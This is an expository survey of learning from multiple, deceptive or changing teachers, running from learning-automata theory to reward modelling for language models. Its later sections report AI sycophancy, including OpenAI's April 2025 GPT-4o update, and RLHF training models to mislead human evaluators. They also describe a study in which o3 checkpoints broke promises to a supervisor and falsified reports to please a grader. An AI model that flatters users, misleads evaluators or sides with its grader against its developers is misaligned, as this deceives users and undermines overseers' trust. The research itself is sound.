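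Thathachar and Bhakthavathsalam (1978) then studied learners that have two teachers and adjust their choice probabilities. Baba (1983), in *On the learning behaviors of variable-structure stochastic automaton*, extended the reward-inaction rule to any number of teachers and showed that it remains absolutely expedient and ε-optimal. In *The absolutely expedient nonlinear reinforcement schemes under the unknown multiteacher environment* (1983), he proved the same for a broader class of rules. He measured progress by the "average weighted reward", the expected number of teachers who approve of the learner's next action.

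### Baba's rule and its proof

A third work, Baba (1983), in *Learning Behaviors of Stochastic Automata and Some Applications*, covers graded replies between 0 and 1 and penalties that vary over time. Let s be the average of the teachers' penalties on one trial. With yes-or-no replies, 1 − s is the share of teachers who approve. In the reward-inaction version, if the learner chose action i, the update is

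pᵢ → pᵢ + a(1 − s)(1 − pᵢ)

pⱼ → pⱼ − a(1 − s)pⱼ for every other action j

If a = 0.1 and pᵢ = 0.5, approval from two of three teachers raises pᵢ to 0.533. Baba's full class of rules also lets the probabilities of the other actions rise after penalties, as long as they all change by the same percentage.

The theorem requires the same action to have the lowest expected sum of penalties at every trial, by at least some fixed margin, whatever has happened before. The penalties can change over time as long as that action stays best by that margin, and individual teachers can prefer other actions.

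The first of the proof's three steps shows that the best action gains probability on average at every trial. With two actions A and B, the expected gain of A is a·p_A·p_B·(C_B − C_A), where C_A and C_B are the penalty probabilities averaged over the teachers.

The second step shows that the probability of the best action converges to 0 or 1 in every run. It must converge because it rises on average and cannot exceed 1. Its limit cannot be strictly between 0 and 1, because its expected increase there would not shrink to zero.

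The last step bounds the chance of ending at 0. It uses the exponential function that Norman used for a single teacher, but applies it to the probability of not choosing the best action. Baba shows that for some positive constant x, which does not depend on the step size, the expected value of this function never rises. As in Norman's argument, the chance of ending at 0 is then at most the function's starting value, which goes to zero as the step size shrinks.

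### The lowest total can leave one teacher badly off

Suppose three teachers penalise action A with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and each penalises action B with probability 0.4. The penalty probabilities sum to 1.1 for A and 1.2 for B, so a learner with a small enough step almost always ends up choosing A. The third teacher then penalises nine in ten of the learner's actions, whereas each teacher would penalise four in ten if the learner chose B.

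One of Baba's suggested applications is a fishing fleet choosing among several areas of sea. Each ship acts as a teacher that penalises an area after a poor catch. With these numbers, the rule would send the fleet to area A, even though the third ship has a poor catch there nine times in ten.

The learner can also ask just one teacher per trial, chosen at random. The chance of a penalty is 1.1/3 = 0.367 for A and 1.2/3 = 0.4 for B, so the expected step is the same as before, but the steps are noisier because each reply is all or nothing. With a = 0.01 and an even start, the chance of ending on B is about 0.45% according to bounds like Norman's, compared with about 0.05% when all three teachers reply. In either case, p_A would take about 8,800 trials to reach 0.95 if every step equalled its expected value. To match the lower risk, the learner who asks one teacher needs a step about 30% smaller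 and therefore about 40% more trials. It still uses about half as many replies in total, because it needs one per trial instead of three.

The outcome depends heavily on who the teachers are and how the designer combines their replies. If a fourth teacher joins who agrees with the third, the sums become 2.0 and 1.6, and B wins. B also wins if the third teacher's reply has more than 1.2 times the weight of each of the others. In *Stochastic Learning Automata*, Ünsal mentions such weights, along with logic gates that turn several replies into one. For his work on automated vehicles, he used OR gates, which pass on a penalty if any teacher gives one. The next table applies four such rules to the three teachers, assuming they reply independently.

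| The learner receives | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Learner favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average reply | 0.367 | 0.400 | A |
| A penalty if all three penalise (AND gate) | 0.009 | 0.064 | A |
| A penalty if at least two penalise | 0.172 | 0.352 | A |
| A penalty if anyone penalises (OR gate) | 0.919 | 0.784 | B |

Each rule reduces the group to a single teacher, so the guarantees for one teacher still hold, but the goal depends on the rule. With an OR gate, the learner earns a reward only if everyone approves, so it maximises the product of the approval rates. This product, which economists call Nash welfare, favours actions that nobody strongly opposes.

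### What a pooled reward model learns

Preference data resemble the version with one random teacher, since most pairs get a label from only one rater. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard method as fitting one reward model to the pooled win probability, which is the average over all raters of the chance that an answer wins a comparison.

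Labels contain less information than the automaton's penalties, because they show only which answer a teacher prefers, not by how much. Suppose the first two teachers penalised A 39% of the time instead of 10%. The penalty probabilities would sum to 1.68 for A and 1.2 for B, so the automaton would choose B. But if each teacher labels the answer they penalise less often as better, two thirds of the labels still favour A.

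In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as a rater's identity, "hidden context". They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is each answer's average probability of winning against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score.

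*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the minimum loss, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the answer's score, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

A small example shows what this can do. Five raters compare three answers, and the table gives how satisfied they would be with each.

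| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of three raters | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Satisfaction of the other two | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average satisfaction | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Answer A has the highest average satisfaction, and 60% of raters prefer it to each alternative. The reward model still ranks B first, because B wins every comparison with C. A would come first if the raters never saw C, so the ranking of A and B depends on an answer that is nobody's favourite.

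This matters for language models because they often write many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though someone must still decide when two answers count as close. They also note that many developers replace several raters' labels on a pair with the majority label before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win, which puts A first.

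Pooling should at least respect unanimous preferences. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) studies raters who share a safety rule but otherwise want different things. It uses the Borda result to prove that, with unlimited data, the reward model keeps the true order of any pair on which the crowd is consistent. The proof also assumes that the model can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues report that the guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. One set of weights must then fit every comparison, so the model may rank an answer below one that every rater likes less.

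### Why labels cannot reveal average satisfaction

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of satisfaction from reading about it, and the other 20%, who are poorer, gain ten. Including the information raises average satisfaction by 1.2 units, yet 80% of users would label the answer without it as better. The labels would be the same if the poorer students gained only half a unit, but then leaving the information out would give higher average satisfaction.

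No method can tell these two cases apart from the labels alone, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings would work better if people reported their satisfaction honestly and on a common scale, because a model fitted to them by least squares learns the average rating.

Pooled labels sometimes give the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the ranking matches average satisfaction if raters' deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each answer. Controversial answers violate the second condition because opinions about them vary more.

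Halpern and colleagues consider raters whose satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1 and who choose the better answer with probability σ(η × gap). At η = 10, for example, a rater picks an answer that is better by 0.3 about 95% of the time. They report that in the worst case, for large η, the best answer is at least about η times as satisfying on average as the one the pooled reward model ranks first. If each rater contributes only one label, no method can guarantee a factor smaller than about η/2.

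Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It skips the scores and trains a model whose answers do as well as possible in direct comparisons against any rival model. In the example with five raters, it would always give answer A, so two of the raters would always get the answer they like least.

### Detecting disagreement in the data

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on Anthropic's dataset of conversations. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A model trained on the combined data isn't told which criterion produced each label. The researchers tested it with jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and recorded how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

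Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that the labels conflict. A risk-averse developer can judge an answer by the bottom 1% of its range.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Ranks helpfulness pairs correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
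| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with score ranges | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ranges alone didn't help, but risk aversion cut the rate of harmful preferences to about half that of the ordinary pooled model. The method also detected the conflict without knowing the criteria. In one version, the answer itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. These results concern reward models, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on them. Judging every answer by its worst scores also gives a small group nearly a veto, which is desirable for dangerous requests but would count against the Pell Grant information.

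### Weights for expertise and models of individual raters

Developers can learn more if they record who gave each label. If the labels are split evenly between two answers, every rater may be indifferent, or the raters may form two groups with firm, opposite preferences. Developers can't distinguish these cases with only one label per rater. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the mix of rater types, under certain assumptions about how people choose.

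In the simplest rater-specific model, everyone has the same ranking but some people judge more reliably. In Liu and colleagues' version, rater i prefers the better answer with probability σ(βᵢ × gap), where βᵢ measures expertise. For a gap of one, a rater with β = 2 is right 88% of the time and one with β = 0.5 is right 62% of the time. If the developer knows both β values, a label from the first rater gives about seven times as much information about the gap. Some methods therefore choose both which pair to label next and whom to ask.

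Expertise can vary by subject, so newer models let β depend on the type of prompt or on the rater's background. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets β depend on the rater's background and allows it to be zero for uninformed raters or negative for adversarial ones.

Such weights can do harm when people disagree about values. In the Pell Grant example, the low-income students consistently contradict the majority. If all the labels concerned questions like this one, the best fit would give these students a negative β, and their labels would count as evidence for the opposite of what they want.

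A personalised reward model avoids this by allowing different rankings. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small set of basic scores shared by all raters and a list of weights for each rater. For example, if the basic scores measure clarity and attention to costs, a wealthy student might have weights of (1, 0) and a poorer student (1, 2). Because the basic scores are shared, adding a rater means learning only a few weights. Liu and colleagues describe a related model that uses information about the rater, so it could make predictions even for someone who has not labelled anything.

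Even a perfect model of each rater's choices doesn't show how much that rater cares compared with others. The labels depend only on the product of β, which measures how reliably a rater chooses the option they prefer, and the gap in satisfaction between the options. If two people both choose A over B 95% of the time, one may care much more than the other but choose less carefully. To average their satisfaction, a developer has to assume a common scale, for example that everyone's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1.

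The developer also has to decide whether to serve the average user, a particular group or each user separately. Personalisation avoids a single compromise, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

### What response times add

People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take can reveal what the label leaves out. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. If z is +1 when the person chooses the first answer and −1 otherwise, and t is the time taken, then

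gap = E[z] / (2·E[t])

This helps most with strong preferences. When the gap grows from three to six, the chance of choosing the better answer rises only from 95% to 99.8%, but the average response time falls by almost half.

Sun and colleagues wanted a model to predict a new person's preferences from a few examples in its input, without retraining. They proved that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, cannot do this from labels alone, even with unlimited examples. It succeeds with response times averaged over many people who share the same preferences. The negative result is specific to this learner. In the same setting, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would recover the new person's preferences from enough of their labels.

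In their experiments, response times also raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on simulated people unlike those in the training data, but accuracy on familiar types of people fell from 92.5% to 90.5%. In records of 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples from an unfamiliar group.

Decision time is harder to measure when people choose between long texts, because much of the delay comes from reading. The formula also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a cautious rater who takes longer over every choice would appear to have weaker preferences than a hasty one, and would count for less in an average based on these estimates.

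## A teacher who is wrong more often than right

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the teacher's feedback favours the better answer. In the literature on learning automata, a teacher is called informative if it is right more than half the time, and deceptive if it is wrong more than half the time. A teacher can be deceptive without meaning to be. For instance, raters who share a false belief will usually reject the correct answer.

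Suppose a learner must choose between answers A and B, only one of which is correct. The teacher replies "right" or "wrong", and each reply is accurate with probability p. If A is correct and p is 0.7, the teacher replies "right" to A 70% of the time and to B 30% of the time. The same is true if B is correct and p is 0.3. Every series of replies has the same probability in both cases, so the learner can't tell them apart, however much feedback it gets.

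No learning rule can have a better than 50% chance of success both when A is correct and when B is correct. If a rule chooses A with probability x in the first case, it also chooses A with probability x in the second, so its chances of success are x and 1 − x. A reward-inaction learner with a small step size almost always ends up choosing A, whichever answer is correct. It is still ε-optimal, because ε-optimality depends only on how often the teacher penalises each action.

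For an automatic grader with this error pattern, J is 2p − 1, so p = 0.3 gives J = −0.4, and GRPO then makes right answers rarer. If 70% of preference labels favour A, this could mean either that A is better and 30% of labels are flipped, or that B is better and 70% are flipped. Methods that correct for reversed labels therefore assume a flip rate below one half.

The same symmetry arises when an observer tries to infer what people want from what they do. Someone who orders coffee every day may like coffee and choose what they like best, or may like tea and choose what they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each outcome to that person, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Reversing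 both leaves the behaviour unchanged, so even a complete record of someone's behaviour cannot rule out the reversed explanation.

The two explanations are almost equally simple, because a computer program can reverse a planner and a reward function with very little extra code. Simplicity therefore gives the observer little reason to reject the perverse explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs an assumption about the person that cannot come from observation. For a learner with a fallible teacher, the usual assumption is that p exceeds one half.

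The learner may not need that assumption if it knows how the possible answers are related. Suppose it knows that exactly one of three answers is correct. A teacher with p = 0.7 approves of the correct answer 70% of the time and of each wrong answer 30% of the time. With p = 0.3, these rates are swapped. In both cases, the correct answer is the one whose approval rate differs from the other two, and that rate also shows which kind of teacher the learner has.

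### Searching a line with an informative teacher

In the stochastic point location problem, a learner searches for a target on a line. At each trial it names a point, and the teacher says whether the target lies to the left or right, answering correctly with probability p. Oommen (1997), in *Stochastic Searching on the Line and Its Applications to Parameter Learning*, wanted to use this kind of search to set the parameters of optimisation programs, which make slow progress if a parameter is too small and can overshoot if it is too large.

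His method needs an informative teacher. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal steps. The learner moves one step in the direction the teacher gives, then asks again. It stays where it is if the step would take it outside the interval.

The learner never stops moving, but it spends most of its time near the target. On each side of the target, every step closer multiplies the long-run share of visits by p/(1 − p), and the nearest point on one side has the same share as the nearest point on the other. In one of Oommen's examples, N is 8 and the target is 0.65, which lies between the points 0.625 and 0.75. With p = 0.7, the learner spends 60% of its time at those two points.

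The table gives the learner's long-run average position when the target is 0.9123.

| Steps N | p = 0.70 | p = 0.85 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.747 | 0.834 | 0.864 |
| 16 | 0.886 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| 64 | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| 1,024 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.913 |

The learner's position at any one moment is less accurate than its average position. With N = 64 and p = 0.7, its standard deviation is about 0.026. This shrinks to zero as N grows, but a finer grid makes the search slower because, far from the target, the learner advances by (2p − 1)/N per trial on average. In Oommen's simulations with N = 64 and a start at 0.5, the average position came within 0.5% of the target in under 128 trials for p = 0.7, and in under 64 for p = 0.85. With N = 1,024, the search would take about sixteen times as long.

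A deceptive teacher drives this learner away from the target. With eight steps, a target of 0.65 and p = 0.3, the learner spends 54% of its time at 0, the end farther from the target, and about 1.5% at the two points next to the target.

### Three automata and a table of possible answers

Raghunath, Oommen and Kuipers, in *Parameter Learning from Stochastic Teachers and Stochastic Compulsive Liars*, developed a method that works with either kind of teacher. It divides the interval into three equal parts and gives each part its own reward-inaction automaton. Each automaton chooses the left or right half of its part, picks a random point in that half, and asks the teacher which way the target lies from there. The reply counts as a reward if it names the same side the automaton chose, and as a penalty if it doesn't.

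Suppose p is 0.8 and the target lies to the left of the whole part. The automaton then receives a penalty 20% of the times it chooses the left half and 80% of the times it chooses the right half, so it learns to choose the left. If the target is inside the part, the automaton learns to choose the half that contains it, though the difference between the penalty probabilities is smaller. For a target of 0.9123 in the part from 0.667 to 1, they are 80% for the left half and 52% for the right.

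After a fixed number of trials, each automaton outputs "left" or "right" if it has almost settled on that half, and "inside" if it has settled on neither. With an informative teacher and reliable automata, only seven of the 27 combinations of outputs can occur. For example, if one automaton outputs "left", any automaton to its right must also output "left".

| Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Parts to keep |
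|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | 1 |
| Inside | Left | Left | 1 |
| Right | Left | Left | 1 and 2 |
| Right | Inside | Left | 2 |
| Right | Right | Left | 2 and 3 |
| Right | Right | Inside | 3 |
| Right | Right | Right | 3 |

If the verdicts are "right, left, left", the target may be in the right half of part 1 or the left half of part 2, so the learner keeps both. It then divides what remains into three new parts and repeats until the interval is small enough. The verdict "inside" should be rare, because a reward-inaction automaton eventually settles on one half even if both are equally good. The table still keeps the part that contains the target, whichever half that part's automaton settles on.

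Raghunath and colleagues proved that the remaining interval contains the target with probability as close to one as desired, given a small enough step size and enough trials. The step size matters because a single wrong verdict can discard the target. One of the step sizes they tried was 0.2. At that size, Norman's bounds for reward-inaction imply that an automaton whose part doesn't contain the target has at most a 0.3% chance of settling on the wrong verdict when p = 0.8, but a chance between about 3% and 6% when p = 0.65.

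### How a deceptive teacher gives itself away

When p is below 0.5, each automaton learns to choose the half that points away from the target. Verdicts that should be "right, left, left" become "left, right, right", which is not in the table, so the learner can infer that the teacher is deceptive. The only patterns that don't reveal deception are "left, left, left" and "right, right, right". They turn into each other, so an informative teacher with a target near 0 looks the same as a deceptive one with a target near 1.

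To rule out these two patterns, the learner starts with a wider interval, from −1 to 2, divided into three parts at 0 and 1. The target is known to be in the middle part, so the first automaton should output "right" and the third should output "left". If they output the opposite, the teacher is deceptive, and the learner swaps rewards and penalties from then on. It then searches the original interval as if the teacher were right with probability 1 − p.

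Raghunath and colleagues give an example with p = 0.1 and a target of 0.9123. The first round produced "left, left, right", which showed that the teacher was wrong more often than right. Ten more rounds narrowed the interval to between 0.906 and 0.915, and the learner took the midpoint, about 0.91, as its estimate. Each round used 250 trials for each of the three automata, so the whole search used 8,250 replies.

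The next table shows average estimates over 50 runs with a step size of 0.2.

| Probability p of a correct reply | Average final estimate (target 0.9123) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.9123 |
| 0.20 | 0.9122 |
| 0.35 | 0.9065 |
| 0.80 | 0.9123 |
| 0.90 | 0.9123 |

Learning was about as fast with p = 0.1 as with p = 0.8. In both cases the estimate reached about 0.83 after one round of the main search and 0.926 after three. With p = 0.35, it took 25 rounds to reach the value in the table. The program returns to the full interval whenever a later round produces an impossible pattern, which probably explains part of this delay. With the tested settings, the method converged consistently when p was below 0.4 or above 0.6. When p is closer to one half, it needs smaller steps and more trials per round.

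### Why the method needs a fixed error rate and a known interval

The learner judges the teacher only in the first round and relies on that judgment for the rest of the search. If p later moves from 0.3 to 0.7, the learner will keep reversing replies that are now mostly correct. The error rate must also be the same everywhere on the line. A teacher might be right about points below 0 or above 1, where the answer is obvious, but wrong about points near the target. Raghunath and colleagues therefore assume that widening the interval doesn't affect the teacher's replies. In *A Solution to the Stochastic Point Location Problem in Metalevel Nonstationary Environments*, Oommen, Kim and colleagues (2008) reported the first known solution for a teacher who changes over time.

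The learner also has to know that the target lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise it can't know the correct answers to the questions about the outer parts. For example, an informative teacher with a target at −5 and a deceptive one with a target at 5 would both answer "left, left, left".

Glimsdal and Granmo (2019), in *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments*, criticise relying on a separate first phase, because an early mistake about the teacher misleads the whole search. They illustrate their method with a prisoner who faces a row of doors, one of which leads to freedom. A guard stands between each pair of neighbouring doors. Each day the prisoner asks one guard whether the door to freedom is to the guard's left or right. A fixed share of the guards always lie, and the guards change places every morning, so the prisoner can't learn which ones lie.

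The method assigns a probability to each combination of door and share of truthful guards, and updates all of them after every reply. It can therefore revise its estimate of how many guards are truthful during the search. In simulations, it outperformed the competing methods with both informative and deceptive teachers, except two that were given the error rate in advance.

With three doors, this works when the middle door is correct, because the two guards' replies usually point toward each other if most guards are truthful and away from each other if most lie. It fails when the correct door is at either end. Guards at both positions say "left" 75% of the time if the first door is correct and 75% of guards are truthful, but also if the last door is correct and only 25% are truthful. To distinguish these cases, the prisoner must ask a question from beyond the end of the row, which the wider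 interval allows.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

Human raters are usually right, but they may be wrong more often than right on a particular kind of question. Flattery is a likely cause. Researchers call a language model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear when they need correction or criticism. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both when they considered hypothetical situations and when they talked to the model themselves.

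Accuracy can coincide with lower ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and challenged its answers to factual questions. It was accurate 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree strongly with the user. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or drafted emails with one of these versions or a milder sycophantic one. Participants rated the most accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

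The participants were not rating the factual answers, however, so the study doesn't show that they preferred false statements. They may have disliked the accurate version's tone. The strongly sycophantic version also scored no better than the ordinary one.

Preference datasets give more direct evidence about the labels developers use. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automatic grader to measure how strongly each answer endorsed what the user had said. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, the preferred answer was more validating than the other in 28.4% of cases, less validating in 19.8%, and equally validating in the rest. This gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 10.6 in Anthropic's dataset, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Much of this preference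 for validation was harmless because the user was right.

The averages hide large differences, though. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment. If the less validating answer is better in such cases, the Chatbot Arena voters are a deceptive teacher on these questions, because more than 61% of their votes between answers that differ in validation go to the worse one. The votes don't show why voters preferred an answer, since the two answers usually come from different models and may also differ in clarity or detail.

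An automatic judge can have a similar bias if its instructions reward agreeable qualities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO, using scoring instructions that emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points more common with the instructions that emphasised these values. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to cause the problem. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

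Persuasive mistakes can mislead raters too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with training on whether answers are correct. When the reward was correctness, people's approval rose only slightly or fell, and their false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect reward. The researchers conclude that the imperfect reward teaches models to exploit human weaknesses and to persuade evaluators even when the models are wrong. On reading questions, models trained on correctness often gave unconvincing explanations for correct answers, so people marked those answers "unsure".

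### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25th and began to withdraw it three days later.

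The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the ratings have 30% of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.05. If their weight rises to 50% and both signals stay the same, the flattering answer leads by 0.05.

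OpenAI's automatic tests looked good before the release, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial had relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training. If users' approval favours flattery, a flattering model will do well in such a trial, so the trial can't reveal the error. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company said it would add one. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

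### Models that side with the grader

A model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that tries to do what its developers want will give the same answers unless the grader's rewards conflict with what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts to see whether a model follows the grader or the developers.

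*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, memos and similar documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The experiment used early and late versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The full paper reports how often each copy broke its promise.

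| Version of the model | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also instilled conflicting preferences about programming style and measured the results on 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader, but their choices changed little in conflicts between users, company leaders and European law. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

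To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

This tendency could make a deceptive grader more harmful. An automaton follows a bad teacher only on the actions it has been rewarded for, but a model that has learned to work out what its grader accepts could follow the grader's errors on tasks it has never seen.

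### What questions with known answers can calibrate

The wider interval of Raghunath and colleagues works because the learner asks two kinds of question whose answers it already knows. Developers can likewise mix questions with known answers into the work of raters and graders. If the error rate is the same on all questions, a few dozen of these checks can be enough to tell an informative teacher from a deceptive one. A developer who goes by the majority of 25 replies would misjudge a teacher with p = 0.7 less than 2% of the time. With p = 0.55, the same confidence takes about 440 checks.

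The checks also estimate the error rate, which the corrected loss for reversed labels requires. If a rater answers 80 of 100 known questions correctly, the estimated flip rate is 20%, with a standard error of four percentage points.

These figures apply to other questions only if the rater is equally reliable on them. Suppose 5% of questions are ones where the worse answer flatters the user, and raters are right on only 38% of these but on 90% of the rest. A random set of 100 checks would include about five of the flattering kind, and the raters would get about 87% right overall. To the developer, they would look slightly less reliable but not deceptive. Reversing all their labels would be far worse than leaving them unchanged.

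The developer can look for such patterns by checking each kind of question separately, but this can require thousands of questions with known answers. The test set that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built to measure sycophancy combines five subjects, seven kinds of pressure on the model, and different levels of stakes and of openness to disagreement, which makes 210 combinations. Checking each combination 25 times would take 5,250 questions. Results from one group of raters also may not hold for another. When the stakes went from low to high, the preference for validating answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's dataset.

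Checks can also become outdated as the model learns. Raters who reliably reject the clumsy mistakes of an untrained model may accept the more persuasive mistakes of a trained one, even if their standards haven't changed. The developer therefore has to keep adding the model's recent answers to the checks and independently find out which are correct. This is feasible when the answer is a program the developer can test thoroughly or a fact an expert can look up. It is much harder for questions that even experts can't settle, and matters of taste may have no correct answer.

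## A teacher whose preferences change over time

Questions with known answers show how reliable raters are now, but the same raters may judge differently next month. A teacher may become stricter or more lenient while the best action stays the same. It may also switch back and forth between a few fixed states, or change in a regular cycle. This section covers changes that don't depend on what the learner does.

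### When only the strictness changes

Suppose a teacher has c = (0.2, 0.4) in a good mood and c = (0.6, 0.8) in a bad one. Action 1 is better by 0.2 in both moods. The expected step of the reward-inaction rule depends on c only through this difference, so the learner drifts toward action 1 equally fast in either mood.

Baba and Sawaragi proved in 1975 that reward-inaction is still ε-optimal when the teacher's preferences change over time, provided that the same action always stays best by at least some fixed margin. Baba later extended this condition to several teachers.

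When the teacher becomes harsher, a learner that always chooses action 1 is penalized 60% of the time instead of 20%, through no error of its own. It is still expedient, because choosing at random under the same conditions would be penalized 70% of the time.

### A teacher who switches between preferences

Tsetlin studied a teacher who switches among several stationary states according to a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. For example, the teacher might swap between c = (0.2, 0.4) and c = (0.4, 0.2) with a fixed probability δ at each trial.

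If swaps are frequent and the step size is small, the learner's probabilities hardly change between swaps, so learning depends on the average of the replies from both states. A teacher who spends 75% of the time in the first state then acts like a stationary teacher with c = (0.25, 0.35), and a reward-inaction learner settles on action 1. Narendra and Thathachar call this a very limited situation, but the ε-optimal rules work well in it. They bring the learner close to the best fixed action, which draws 25% penalties, compared with 20% for a learner that always knew the teacher's state.

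When swaps are rare, the learner has time to adapt to each one. Under the reward-penalty rule, the mean of p₁ approaches 2/3 in the first state and 1/3 in the second. With a = 0.05, its distance from the current state's value shrinks by 3% per trial, a time constant of about 33 trials. After a swap, the mean takes about 23 trials to move from 2/3 to 1/2.

Because the rule is linear, its long-run average penalty has an exact formula:

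0.3 − 0.02a(1 − 2δ) / [1 − (1 − 2δ)(1 − 0.6a)]

| Average time between swaps | Average penalty, a = 0.05 | Average penalty, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trials | 0.296 | 0.276 |
| 100 trials | 0.280 | 0.268 |
| 1,000 trials | 0.269 | 0.267 |
| No swaps | 0.267 | 0.267 |

Choosing at random gives 0.3. The larger step does at least as well as the smaller one at every speed, because small steps only reduce this rule's variation. With a = 1, the learner repeats an action after a reward and switches after a penalty.

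The formula also shows that this rule fails when the teacher swaps on more than half of all trials, because the average penalty then rises slightly above 0.3. Varshavskii and Vorontsova applied their own learner to this problem, and Narendra and Thathachar report that it can be expedient for every switching probability. This learner adjusts its chances of repeating or changing its action, so in principle it can learn to abandon an action that has just earned a reward, which helps when the teacher swaps on almost every trial.

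### Settling against tracking

The reward-inaction rule does worse when swaps are infrequent. Its log-odds, log(p₁/p₂), move by about 0.2a per trial on average, which is 0.01 when a = 0.05. After 1,000 trials in the first state they reach about 10, so p₂ is about 1 in 22,000. If the teacher then swaps, the rule takes another 1,000 trials to return to even odds.

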